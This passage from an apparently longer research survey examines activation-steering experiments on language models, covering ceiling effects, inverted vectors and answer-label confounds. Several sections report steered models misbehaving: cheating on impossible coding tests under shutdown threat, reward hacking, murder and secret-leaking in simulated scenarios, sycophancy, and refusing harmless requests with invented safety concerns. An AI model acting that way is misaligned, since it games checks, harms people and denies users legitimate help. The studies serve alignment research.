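| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 3.9 | +1.0 |

The results match the prediction of the ceiling explanation. The model is already calm and dependable, so adding those vectors does nothing and subtracting them does a lot. It starts out moderately consistent, and adding and subtracting the consistency vector shift this by similar amounts in opposite directions. The calm and nervous vectors point in nearly opposite directions. The model has almost no room to become calmer but plenty of room to become more nervous, so the operation with little effect is adding for the calm vector and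 subtracting for the nervous one, as a ceiling explanation requires. The −20 effect common to adding and subtracting the calm vector is therefore not a good reason to suspect a generic disturbance.

Feng and colleagues describe self-interest as strongly resistant to activation, since even a coefficient of +2 raised its score only to 20.8, and they attribute this to safety training. But if we treat the scores as percentages and convert them to log-odds, they come to −2.99, −2.48, −1.94 and −1.34 at coefficients of −1, 0, +1 and +2, a nearly even step of 0.5 to 0.6 each time. That looks more like a weak vector in both directions than resistance in one. The vector may just be short, because the coefficient multiplies whatever length each vector has. The conversion is rough, since a judge's average score isn't a probability, and the shifts for calm remain uneven after it, at −3.0 when the vector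 is subtracted and +0.1 when it is added. None of the reported averages exceeds 97.7, so the judge's scores may level off before the model's behavior does.

Some ceilings don't appear on the measured scale. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They used the choices to estimate how much the model favoured each task, then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts this value from the model's activations. They used the probe's weights as a "preference vector" and measured steering strength as a fraction of the average activation length.

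Gilg and colleagues also added the vector to the words of the first task in the prompt while subtracting it from the words of the second. As the strength went from −0.06 to +0.06, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect. The design guarantees that the curve is symmetric around 50%, because changing the sign only swaps which task gets the boost, and the results pool both orders of every pair. The curve's steepness and upward slope are the evidence that the vector influences choices.

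Steering only one of the two tasks tests adding and subtracting separately. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one task could stop the model from choosing that task at all, but adding the vector made the model little or no more likely to choose it. When at least one task was harmful, adding and subtracting had effects of roughly equal size. In an earlier sample of mostly harmless pairs, subtracting had seemed to have two to three times as strong an effect as adding. A balanced sample showed that this difference was specific to harmless pairs and not a property of the vector.

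Gilg and colleagues suggest saturation, meaning that the model already values most harmless tasks highly. This explanation fits, since the vector, layer and strength were the same for every kind of pair. But the choice rate had plenty of room to rise, because the model chose the steered task about half the time before any steering, with both positions pooled. The limit must therefore lie in how the model values the tasks, and converting the choice rate to log-odds would not reveal or correct it.

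One check used a prompt that gave the model an evil persona that finds constructive tasks disgusting. With this persona, adding the vector to one of two harmless tasks raised the chance of choosing that task to above 70%. This fits a ceiling explanation, which predicts that adding the vector has more effect when the model values the task less to begin with, but a persona prompt also changes many other things.

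With the same vector, the choice of score can hide a reversal. In open-ended conversation, subtracting it at a strength of 0.05 made the model refuse harmless requests and cite invented safety concerns. Adding it made the model turn away work as beneath it. The model's rating of its own willingness, which was meant to be on a scale from 1 to 10, went from 0 at the negative end to 12 at the positive end. But both signs would lower a compliance score, so the vector's content would seem not to matter.

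### When steering breaks the text first

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, studied how steering damages text rather than how it changes traits. They built vectors for six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and a chronically helpless "loser". Adding and subtracting a vector both eventually made the text incoherent, but adding it did so at smaller strengths and more abruptly for all six personas in both models.

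They argue that amplifying a persona pushes the model into states it rarely enters, while suppressing it moves the model towards neutral text. This is plausible, particularly because they built the vectors by comparing persona prompts with neutral ones, not with opposite ones. But part of the asymmetry may come from the judge. Its coherence score rewards clarity and an absence of hallucinations and confusion, so a model that successfully adopts the hallucinating persona gets a lower score. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, rose about equally in Qwen whether the vector was added or subtracted, but in Llama it rose more when the vector was added.

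A later part of the same study, which compares places to steer, doesn't test a true sign flip. Izawa and colleagues added each vector under a neutral system prompt but subtracted it under a prompt that induced the persona. In the numerical example above, one arm starts at 2 and the other at 5, so both first move through a normal range of values. This is a sensible way to simulate practical use, but it can't show whether the vector itself has unequal effects in the two directions.

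Comparing steering at different places in the model suggests that much of the damage to coherence is avoidable. Each layer has many attention heads, which carry information between words. Izawa and colleagues found three heads in a single layer of each model that had an outsized influence on persona and style. They then measured how much of a trait they could get while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, steering the layer's whole output gave an average of 17.8, while steering only the three heads gave 60.7. Changing where they steered would not have helped so much if humour inevitably made the output incoherent.

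A coefficient that is too high can also make a working vector look useless or even reversed. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B at coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. For most personas, the overall trend across the range was downward. This is probably because garbled text doesn't express any persona well, but someone who tested only the stronger coefficients might conclude that the vector suppresses the trait it was built to promote. Bas and Novak didn't try negative coefficients, so their results cover only half of a sign-flip test. They also found that vectors built from more examples tolerated higher coefficients, so the usable range depends partly on how carefully the vector was made.

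In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) tested adding and subtracting vectors for mathematical concepts over a wide range of strengths. Gangloff steered text about one concept with the vector for a broader concept, as "rectangle" is broader than "square", then fed the text back through the unsteered model to measure how strongly the broader concept registered. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this readout followed the sign of the steering only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it began to follow the sign at 0.24 for subtraction and 0.36 for addition. Above 0.55, both models produced incoherent text and the readout no longer followed the sign.

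Inside the window, two measures gave different results for which sign had the stronger effect. At a strength of 0.36 in the smaller model, adding the vector raised the frequency of the concept's name from 0.51 to 0.69 per 100 words, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.43, so addition had about twice the effect by this measure. But a judge comparing steered with unsteered text detected no increase when Gangloff added the vector and a decrease of 0.18 when Gangloff subtracted it.

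Random directions, however, produced a decrease of 0.11 on the same measure, so more than half of the apparent removal required no mathematical content in the vector. This problem is probably common, because disturbing a model tends to dilute whatever topic its text was about. The dilution adds to the effect of subtracting a vector to remove a topic and reduces the effect of adding one to strengthen it. A vector with equal and opposite effects could therefore seem better at suppressing a topic than at strengthening it. To correct for this, experimenters have to compare each sign with a random vector of the same strength, not only with the unsteered model.

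### When a direction reads the behaviour but does not cause it

The post *Emotion steering moves cheat* reports an experiment on cheating in the small model Gemma-2-2B. LessWrong's automated screening rejected the post under the forum's rule against AI-written or AI-assisted text. The rejection was not a judgment of the experiment, but it is a reason to look closely at the numbers, which are more interesting than the post's main conclusion.

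The model plays a coding assistant on its eighth and last attempt to pass an impossible test, and it is threatened with shutdown if it fails. Each scenario offers a different way to cheat, such as setting a flag that marks the solution as verified or copying an answer from a cached file. The author built an emotion vector from stories about calm and confident characters, and two authorization vectors from different sets of stories about AI agents acting with or without authorization. A second model judged whether the first model had cheated in each answer. The table gives cheating rates in per cent, with strengths of 0.15 for the emotion vector and 0.10 for the authorization vectors.

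| Vector and scenario | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | Content-dependent part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and confident, flag | 4 | 26 | 44 | +20 | −2 |
| Calm and confident, cached file | 0 | 46 | 8 | +4 | −42 |
| Authorization (first set), cached file | 8 | 21 | 33 | +12.5 | −0.5 |
| Authorization (second set), flag | 34 | 76 | 66 | +16 | −26 |

Adding the calm-and-confident vector raised cheating with the flag and subtracting it lowered cheating, which gave almost complete control over the behaviour. With the cached file, both adding and subtracting the vector nearly eliminated cheating. Adding it cut cheating from 46% to 8%, and the process that raised cheating with the flag is unlikely to explain that drop. A floor effect can't explain it either, because a starting rate of 46% left room to move in both directions. Disruption of the model's normal working might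 explain it, but this part of the experiment had no random vectors to test that.

The author calls the authorization vector bidirectional because cheating was higher at +0.10 than at −0.10 in seven of ten comparisons. A sign-flip test also needs to compare both results with the baseline without steering. With the second set of stories, adding and subtracting the vector both reduced cheating with the flag. In a scenario where the model could cheat by sending a false success message, subtracting the first vector cut the cheating rate from 65% to 20%, but adding it raised the rate only to 72%. With 100 answers at each strength, a 7-point rise could easily be chance.

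Next, the author trained probes to detect cheating from the model's activations during an answer, then subtracted the probe's direction while the model wrote new answers. Across three set-ups, the cheating rate changed by −10, +3 and +7 percentage points according to one judge, and by 0, −30 and +2 according to another. The author concludes that adding directions changes how often the model cheats, but subtracting them does not.

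That conclusion doesn't follow, because subtracting the emotion and authorization vectors had some of the largest effects in the experiment. The subtraction that failed used a different direction, the probe direction, at a later layer. The author never added that direction to see whether cheating rose, so there was no sign flip to interpret. It remains plausible that the probe detects cheating but its direction doesn't cause it. Some support comes from related probes, which the author trained on activations from before the answer began. On conditions included in their training, these probes ranked a cheating answer above an honest one 80 to 90% of the time. On other conditions they did no better than chance, so they had apparently learned to recognise the scenario and its steering rather than cheating.

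The measurements are too noisy to show whether adding and subtracting a steering vector have opposite effects. One judge counted 80% of the unsteered answers to the flag scenario as cheating, while the other counted 33% of the same answers. The author estimates that an effect of 20 points in a single set-up could go undetected.

Another part of the experiment varied a single internal feature, which the author chose because it was associated with cheating. Setting the feature to zero raised cheating by about 25 points, and so did setting it very high. Zeroing a feature is not the exact opposite of setting it very high, but if this feature drove cheating, we would still expect the two changes to have opposite effects. The author's explanation is that both disrupt the model's deliberation. Repeating the test on randomly chosen features would show whether the result is specific to this one.

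Gilg and colleagues found a clearer case of a direction that predicts preferences without controlling them when they repeated their experiment on Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger model than Gemma. The probe's predictions correlated with Qwen's preferences at 0.946, compared with 0.874 at the layer they steered in Gemma. But going from a strength of −0.05 to +0.05 changed the chance of choosing the steered task by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Raising the strength to as much as 2.0 produced no steady increase. Adding and subtracting the vector both had little effect, as we'd expect if the direction predicts preferences but doesn't influence them. However, this was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen uses different components to process different words, so another steering method might still work.

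Gangloff's vectors for mathematical concepts suggest how a vector can be very good at identifying texts about a concept but do little to make the model write about it. Besides each concept vector, Gangloff computed the direction that most increases the probability of writing the concept's name. The two were almost perpendicular, with a median cosine of 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger, about what unrelated directions would give. For emotions, the average cosine was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger, which is still small but several times higher.

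A model may not rely on a direction even if steering along it works well. Gilg and colleagues could change nearly all of Gemma's choices by steering with the preference vector, but when they deleted that direction from the activations, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98 to 99% of pairs. Deleting random directions changed more of its choices, with agreement between 75 and 97%. The model may spread its preferences over many directions, so that deleting one has little effect, even though steering strongly along it can override the rest.

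## Vectors that detect a concept but steer against it

Qwen's wealth-seeking vector detected the concept well but suppressed it when added. Torop and colleagues call this an inverted-steering vector, which they define by three conditions. The vector separates examples with the concept from examples without it. It has a large effect of the wrong sign, so adding it lowers the concept score and subtracting it raises the score. The effect is also roughly monotonic, so the score generally keeps falling as the coefficient rises.

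AUC measures separation as the chance that the vector ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Effect size is the highest score at any zero or negative coefficient minus the lowest score at any zero or positive coefficient. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between coefficient and score, which is −1 if the score falls each time the coefficient increases. Effect size and monotonicity exclude coefficients that damage the output.

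Selecting by effect size alone would include vectors whose sign makes no difference. If a score starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.9 whether we add or subtract the vector, the formula gives an effect of 0.4. The monotonicity condition excludes this case because the curve is U-shaped. It still allows one-sided effects, so a vector can count as inverted if it raises the score when subtracted but does nothing when added.

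### A strong effect with the wrong label

Torop and colleagues looked for inverted vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, covering five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards), refusal and truthfulness. In their questions, "corrigibility" means agreeing to become less helpful, honest or harmless, which is undesirable.

They steered one attention head at a time. For each head, they computed a difference-of-means vector from multiple-choice answers that did and didn't show the concept. If the vector separated the two kinds of answer well, they steered with it at more than 40 strengths between −200 and 200. For each of the 15 pairs of model and concept, they kept the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest regular ones, then measured all 90 vectors again on new questions.

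The wealth-seeking vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, and steering with it had an effect of 0.5 and a monotonicity of −1. A reversal this clear rules out generic damage, so the vector does causally influence wealth-seeking answers. But its name implies that adding it promotes wealth-seeking, and the same result shows that it doesn't.

Experimenters will miss the wrong label if they report only the size of the content-dependent part and not its sign, or if they see the results before deciding which end of the vector to name after the concept.

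The inversion also appears in ordinary text. In one example, someone asks Qwen to agree to poke fun at people who ask basic arithmetic questions. Without steering, Qwen politely declines. With an inverted corrigibility vector subtracted at strength 30, it agrees and suggests a joke.

We can't estimate how common inversion is from the 90 vectors, because Torop and colleagues chose them for their strength. For Gemma, they also counted strong vectors among all the candidates. Across the five concepts, a total of 529 head vectors separated the examples well enough to test. Of these, 85 were clearly inverted and 95 clearly regular, with an effect of at least 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, 21 were inverted and 32 regular. So among the Gemma heads with a clear effect, good detection poorly predicted the sign.

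Most steering vectors act on a layer's whole output rather than on one head, and inversion was much rarer there. Among 91 candidates in Gemma's layer outputs, 4 were inverted and 13 were regular at the lower bar, and no inverted vector had an effect of 0.3 or more. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary steering vectors, though the result comes from one model.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a wrong-sign result at the level of whole layers. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From the fifth layer on, a probe perfectly separated the two kinds of question. But adding the difference-of-means vector made the model refuse less often and fabricate more answers. The vector's label is harder to judge here, because the vector separates fake entities from real ones, while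 the behaviour is refusing to answer. The vector may track whether an entity is fake, in which case the mistake was to assume that a stronger signal would produce more refusals.

### Predicting the sign from later heads

Finding the sign by trial is slow, since the model has to write answers at many steering strengths and a judge has to score them. Torop and colleagues predict the sign before the model writes anything, based on how steering one head affects the heads in later layers.

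They run the model on a question without an answer and stop at the last token. For each later head that detects the concept well, they record how far its activation lies along that head's own concept vector. They then run the question again while adding α times the earlier head's vector, and record the change. Averaging over questions gives

response(α) = average change along the later head's vector / standard deviation without steering

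They repeat this at many strengths, find the slope of the response against α, and then average the slopes over all the later heads.

Suppose a later head's activations normally have a standard deviation of 2 along its vector. If steering the earlier head at +5 lowers them by 1 on average and steering it at −5 raises them by 1, the responses are −0.5 and +0.5 standard deviations, and the slope is −0.1. Making the earlier head look as if the concept were present has made the later head look as if the concept were absent. If the average slope is negative, the prediction is that the vector is inverted.

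This score distinguished inverted from regular vectors with an AUC of 0.91, and a cutoff at zero classified 82% of the 90 vectors correctly. On the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects, the AUC rose to 0.99. Weaker vectors, which the selection left out, are probably harder to classify. For one Gemma head, the calculation took 74 seconds, compared with an estimated hour just to generate the text for a conventional test. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses a related idea to predict whether steering will succeed by measuring how its effect spreads through several tokens and layers.

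Torop and colleagues call the signal in later heads a "diagnostic correlate" and don't claim that it explains the inversion. Its main advantage for a sign-flip test is that experimenters can use it to commit to a sign before they see any behaviour.

Torop and colleagues tested whether flipping signs could improve Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a 2023 method that steers many heads at once. ITI picks the heads that best detect a concept and steers them all with the same sign, so any inverted heads work against the others. Flipping the sign for every head with a negative score improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, which covered promoting and suppressing five concepts in three models. The gains ranged from 0.9% to 138%, with the largest for corrigibility in Gemma.

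All three failures were in Qwen. In one, the aim was to reduce refusal, which a judge scored from 1 to 4. The score was 2.66 without steering. Ordinary ITI lowered it to 2.21, but the version with flipped heads raised it to 2.72.

A closer look at refusal in Gemma shows what the flips contribute. The table gives refusal scores on the same scale.

| Method | Aiming for more refusal | Aiming for less refusal |
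|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| ITI | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| ITI without the heads predicted to be inverted | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| ITI with those heads flipped | 3.18 | 2.15 |

Ordinary ITI had almost no effect in either direction, so someone who tested only that might have concluded that these heads don't influence refusal. Leaving out the inverted heads revealed an effect, and flipping them made it larger. A null result from a group of heads can therefore come from strong effects that cancel out. But the two columns aren't a matched sign-flip test, because Torop and colleagues tuned the number of heads and the strength separately for each aim.

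### When only some inputs move the wrong way

Researchers had already seen steering have the opposite of its intended effect on individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 multiple-choice datasets on chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to its preference for the answer that showed the behaviour. They called an input anti-steerable if the line sloped downwards, which happened for almost half the inputs in several datasets.

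The answer format explained part of this. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that "A" and "B", or "Yes" and "No", showed the behaviour equally often. The vectors still worked better when the behaviour matched one particular letter or word, which differed between datasets. The researchers suspected that in datasets where many inputs moved the wrong way, the vector had captured something about the format rather than the intended behaviour.

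In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 of these datasets and found that about a third of all inputs moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset. Most of their experiments only added the vector, at a strength of 1. Fewer inputs moved the wrong way when the vector separated the two kinds of answer well, and when the differences between individual pairs of answers pointed in similar directions. Braun's master's thesis on the same problem, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

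Anti-steerable inputs and inverted vectors need different remedies. Suppose that adding a vector shifts 67 inputs by +1 and 33 by −1, for an average of +0.34. If subtracting the vector reverses each shift, the average becomes −0.34. A third of the inputs move the wrong way both times, but the averages look like a clean reversal, so finding those inputs requires individual results. Flipping the vector's sign would correct those 33 inputs but spoil the other 67. With an inverted vector, the average itself has the wrong sign, so the average is enough to reveal the problem, and flipping the vector helps overall.

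The two lines of work also seem to conflict on whether good separation protects against backfiring. Braun and colleagues found that it helps, but inverted vectors backfire despite excellent separation. This is probably because Braun and colleagues steered whole layers, where Torop and colleagues found few inverted vectors and no strong ones.

### Why detection and control come apart

Fire engines outside a building are a good sign of a fire, but sending more of them doesn't make the fire bigger. Some attention heads might likewise become active when a concept is present and then suppress it. That would produce an inverted vector, though nobody has shown that the vectors above arise this way. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) raises another possibility in a case study of refusal. A vector that represents a concept well in some heads may force other heads to represent its opposite,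 perhaps because the model packs many concepts into the same dimensions.

Two vectors can also detect a concept almost equally well but have opposite effects on the same behaviour when added. Galeone and colleagues built a second detector of fake entities from the model's output vocabulary, by contrasting cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". Like the difference-of-means vector, it separated fake from real entities almost perfectly, yet the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11. Adding the vocabulary-based vector cut fabrication from about 70% to 40%, whereas adding the difference-of-means vector increased it.

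Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula that shows where the sign comes from. A model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Let Δz be the change that steering makes to each logit, and let r be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. For a small steering step,

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Δz) × σ(r) × corr(r, Δz)

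where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, is how much the step changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, is close to zero when the concept's words are either very unlikely or nearly certain. The third, alignment, is whether the step favours the concept's words over the others. Standard deviations can't be negative, so for small steps a wrong sign has to come from alignment.

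Alignment can be negative even if the vector raises the logit of every word that expresses the concept. Suppose those words have a total probability of 20%, a rival word has 50% and everything else has 30%. If steering adds 1 to the logits of the concept's words and leaves the rest alone, their total probability rises to about 40%. If it also adds 2 to the rival's logit, their total probability falls to about 12%. The sign of the alignment therefore can't be established just by checking which words the vector promotes.

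Shafran and Geva tested the formula's factors on four models and 50 concepts, using web text. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could turn promotion into suppression. Alignment also depended heavily on context. The best direction for promoting a concept in one passage kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. A fixed vector can therefore promote a concept in some passages and suppress it in others, which fits the anti-steerable inputs. An inverted vector would need negative alignment in most contexts, and the formula doesn't explain why a good detector would be negatively aligned so often.

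More often, steering with a good detector has no effect. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested Gemma-2-2B on five kinds of question, including arithmetic and capital cities. A small trained network recovered the right answer from layer 15 activations more than 70% of the time for every kind. Applying the model's own output stage directly to the same activations recovered none of the answers, and steering at the middle layers researchers usually choose had no effect. Across 24 simpler concepts in five models, the accuracy of this direct readout at its best layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

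*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports a similar division among features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of separate components. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up far enough to have an effect made the model repeat "school". Another scored zero as a detector of its associated words, yet turning it up produced fluent sentences about hair. Few features were good at both detecting and steering. Choosing features by their effect on the output instead of by what activates them made steering two to three times as effective.

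A weak detector that fails to steer is less surprising. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 steering set-ups reliably corrected the errors. Erasing the signal the probe used lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions did not, so the signal seems to overlap with activity the model needs to answer correctly.

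Shafran and Geva tried to build detectors that also steer by restricting linear probes to the directions with the highest capacity. Median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But capacity has no sign, so selecting for it can make a weak vector stronger without ensuring that it pushes the right way.

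## Is a successful reversal specific to the named concept?

If adding and subtracting a vector have opposite effects, the vector's direction matters, but its name may still be wrong. Most steering vectors contain more than one concept, and flipping the sign reverses all of them.

Write the vector as v = n + m, where n represents the named concept and m is whatever else differed between the two sets of texts. At small strengths, the effects of the two parts roughly add up:

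effect of adding v ≈ (effect of n) + (effect of m)

effect of subtracting v ≈ −(effect of n) − (effect of m)

Suppose adding an honesty vector lowers misbehaviour by 10 percentage points and subtracting it raises misbehaviour by 10. Honesty could account for all 10 points, or the vector could also encode formality, which accounts for 9 of them. A sign-flip test gives the same result in both cases. The content-dependent part of the effect comes from everything the vector encodes, and the stated content may account for only a small share of it.

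Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, show that an ordinary difference-of-means vector can mix several concepts. They built a medical vector by subtracting the mean activations for general questions and answers from those for biomedical ones, then trained a small sparse autoencoder to split such differences into components. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, four components passed their filters: cell signalling, treatments and procedures, research findings, and diseases. The researchers then steered answers to 128 everyday instructions and had another model name the main concept steering had introduced in each. The names had an average similarity of 0.33 for single components and 0.21 for the whole vector, though filtering explains some of the difference.

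They also built an "unsafe" vector by subtracting safe answers from unsafe ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, its components included advice on avoiding detection, but also a tendency to call the request illegal. Subtracting the vector would reverse both. In one layer of Qwen, the unsafe vector was much more consistent than usual, but only because it was almost entirely about cyberattacks. So even a vector with one clear meaning can have a name that is too broad.

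Conversely, many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested five traits in two models. Their vectors steered in the intended direction, but so did geometrically different ones, and varying the prompts did not distinguish them. They conclude that you can't tell from behaviour alone which concept a vector represents.

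### When the vector carries an answer label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a vector that seemed to repair a model's reasoning but mostly made it give a particular answer. In their test, the model had to say whether a second statement follows from the first ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

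Yuan and Vlachos built the vector from 100 contradictions that the model got right after seeing worked examples and 100 that it got wrong. The vector is the mean of the successes minus the mean of the failures. Both groups contain only contradictions, but the model always answers "contradiction" in the successes and "entailment" in the failures. The vector therefore contains the difference between the two answer words, along with any difference in reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound.

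Steering only on the kinds of question whose answer is "contradiction" raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, but saying "contradiction" every time would achieve the same. A test called cross-rule transfer checks for this by applying the steering vector to related questions that the model already answers correctly. If the vector repairs reasoning, those answers should stay correct. On 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model called 298 of them contradictions, compared with 2 before steering.

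Yuan and Vlachos did not run a sign-flip test. Subtracting the vector would have done little in this model, which already answered "entailment" almost every time. But in a model that gave each answer half the time, a vector that only pushed the model towards one word would seem to control contradiction detection, because the model would catch more contradictions when the vector was added and fewer when it was subtracted.

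Cross-rule transfer alone doesn't settle the question, since a vector that made the model more sensitive to real contradictions might also make it report false ones. A more direct test varied the timing of the steering. Steering only while the model wrote its reasoning corrected none of the contradictions, while steering only at the final answer word corrected all of them, which is hard to reconcile with the vector improving the model's reasoning.

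The collapse on entailment questions occurred at a strength of 1.5, but the paper is inconsistent about weaker steering. According to the text, no strength restored accuracy on contradictions without reducing it on entailments, yet a table lists perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. Even perfect scores wouldn't prove that reasoning had improved. If the model favors "entailment" by 3 units on true entailments and by 1 on contradictions, shifting every question by 2 units towards "contradiction" makes all the answers correct.

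The vector also passed a common control, in which random vectors of the same length and vectors perpendicular to it did not change the answers. These results rule out generic disturbance as the cause, but they don't rule out a push towards the word "contradiction".

As a control, Yuan and Vlachos randomly shuffled which examples counted as successes and failures, but the resulting vector still turned every "entailment" into "contradiction". They attribute this to the confound, but a random shuffle should break the link between group and answer. A more likely cause is that they rescaled every vector to a fixed length. Two shuffled groups have nearly the same average, but rescaling turns even a tiny difference between them into a full-strength vector. If the activations differ mainly by answer word, that difference will tend to lie along the answer-word direction, with a sign that depends on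 the shuffle.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept the steering vector fixed and changed what the answer letters meant. They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected, and built their vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Suppose a vector is meant to push answers from "taboo" to "expected". If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector that encodes the meaning should favour A, while one that encodes the old letter should still favour C.

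With the original letters, steering shifted preferences by an average of 4.63 units of log-likelihood across four models and three pairs of labels. After five reassignments, the shift towards the old letter was still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Adding and subtracting the vector with only the original letters would not have shown whether steering followed the letter or the meaning, because the two always changed together.

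Gao and colleagues isolated a component of the vector that directly affects the choice between letters. It made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the shift towards the old letters. The rest of the vector produced 1%. Removing the letter component revealed no effect of meaning.

Not all vectors have this problem. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, the effect followed the meaning under all five reassignments. In a larger NormBank test that also varied the order and type of the answer symbols, the effect followed the meaning more than the symbol in Qwen, but followed the symbol more in the other three models. Whether a vector carries a letter therefore has to be tested for each model and task.

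### Automated graders, humans and exact answers

A vector's name can also be ambiguous in ordinary text, without any answer letters. The post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B built from 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one has a note that a script will verify the answer and the other has a note that a human will evaluate it. The experimenters subtracted the mean activation for the human prompts from the mean for the script prompts, then added or subtracted the resulting vector at one layer.

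In two simulated scenarios, one of murder and one of corporate espionage, the model became more harmful when steered towards the script and less harmful when steered towards the human. In a coding test that accidentally let the model look up solutions, it tried to do so in 11 of 100 attempts without steering, 6 when steered towards the human and 15 when steered towards the script.

Other results don't fit a single scale from aligned to misaligned. Steering towards the human increased sycophancy on three benchmarks and cheating on a set of impossible coding tasks. In text adventures, steering towards the script made the model more violent but less manipulative. The experimenters think the vector changes the model's persona, but say they aren't sure how to interpret the results.

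One problem is that the prompts changed both the judge and the criterion. A script checks whether an answer is correct, while a human rates how good it is. A commenter separated these by writing four kinds of prompt, with a machine or a human judging either correctness or overall quality. The original vector was a fairly even mix of the two differences, with a cosine of 0.66 with the machine-versus-human direction and 0.76 with the correctness-versus-quality direction. The commenter then removed the overlap between the two directions and steered with each separately. The table gives results at steering strengths of −0.1 and +0.1. The first two result columns are percentages, and higher numbers in the last column mean more reward hacking, or gaming of the stated grading rule.

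| Vector | Murder (− / +) | Leaking secrets (− / +) | Reward hacking (− / +) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 / 88 | 72 / 88 | 13 / 23 |
| Machine versus human only | 72 / 72 | 72 / 72 | 12 / 23 |
| Correctness versus quality only | 56 / 78 | 50 / 92 | 18 / 15 |
| One random vector | 66 / 72 | 78 / 62 | 18 / 17 |

The original vector changed all three behaviours, but apparently not through a single cause. At this strength, the part about who does the grading affected only reward hacking, while the part about what earns a good grade affected mainly murder and leaking. The name "automated grading" is misleading for the second part, though it describes the first reasonably well.

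The separation is less clear at a strength of 0.3, where the machine-versus-human vector also changed the murder rate, from 32% when subtracted to 74% when added. But these scenarios are unreliable with that much steering. The random vector gave a leaking rate of 94% when subtracted and 48% when added, a difference of 46 points, compared with 58 for the original vector. A random vector can therefore appear to control a behaviour in both directions. The commenter described the work as rushed, and one random vector isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

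Another reader suggested that the important part might be the subtraction of "human". Training may have taught Qwen to associate humans with honest, cooperative behaviour, so steering away from "human" could produce the opposite persona. The vector can't distinguish this from the experimenters' account, because

script − human = (script − no note) + (no note − human)

and adding the vector adds both terms. To test the second term separately, the experimenters compared prompts that had no note about grading with prompts that mentioned a human grader. In the murder and espionage scenarios, steering towards the human again reduced harmful behaviour, but steering away from the human did not increase it. They concluded that most of the harm came from steering towards the script.

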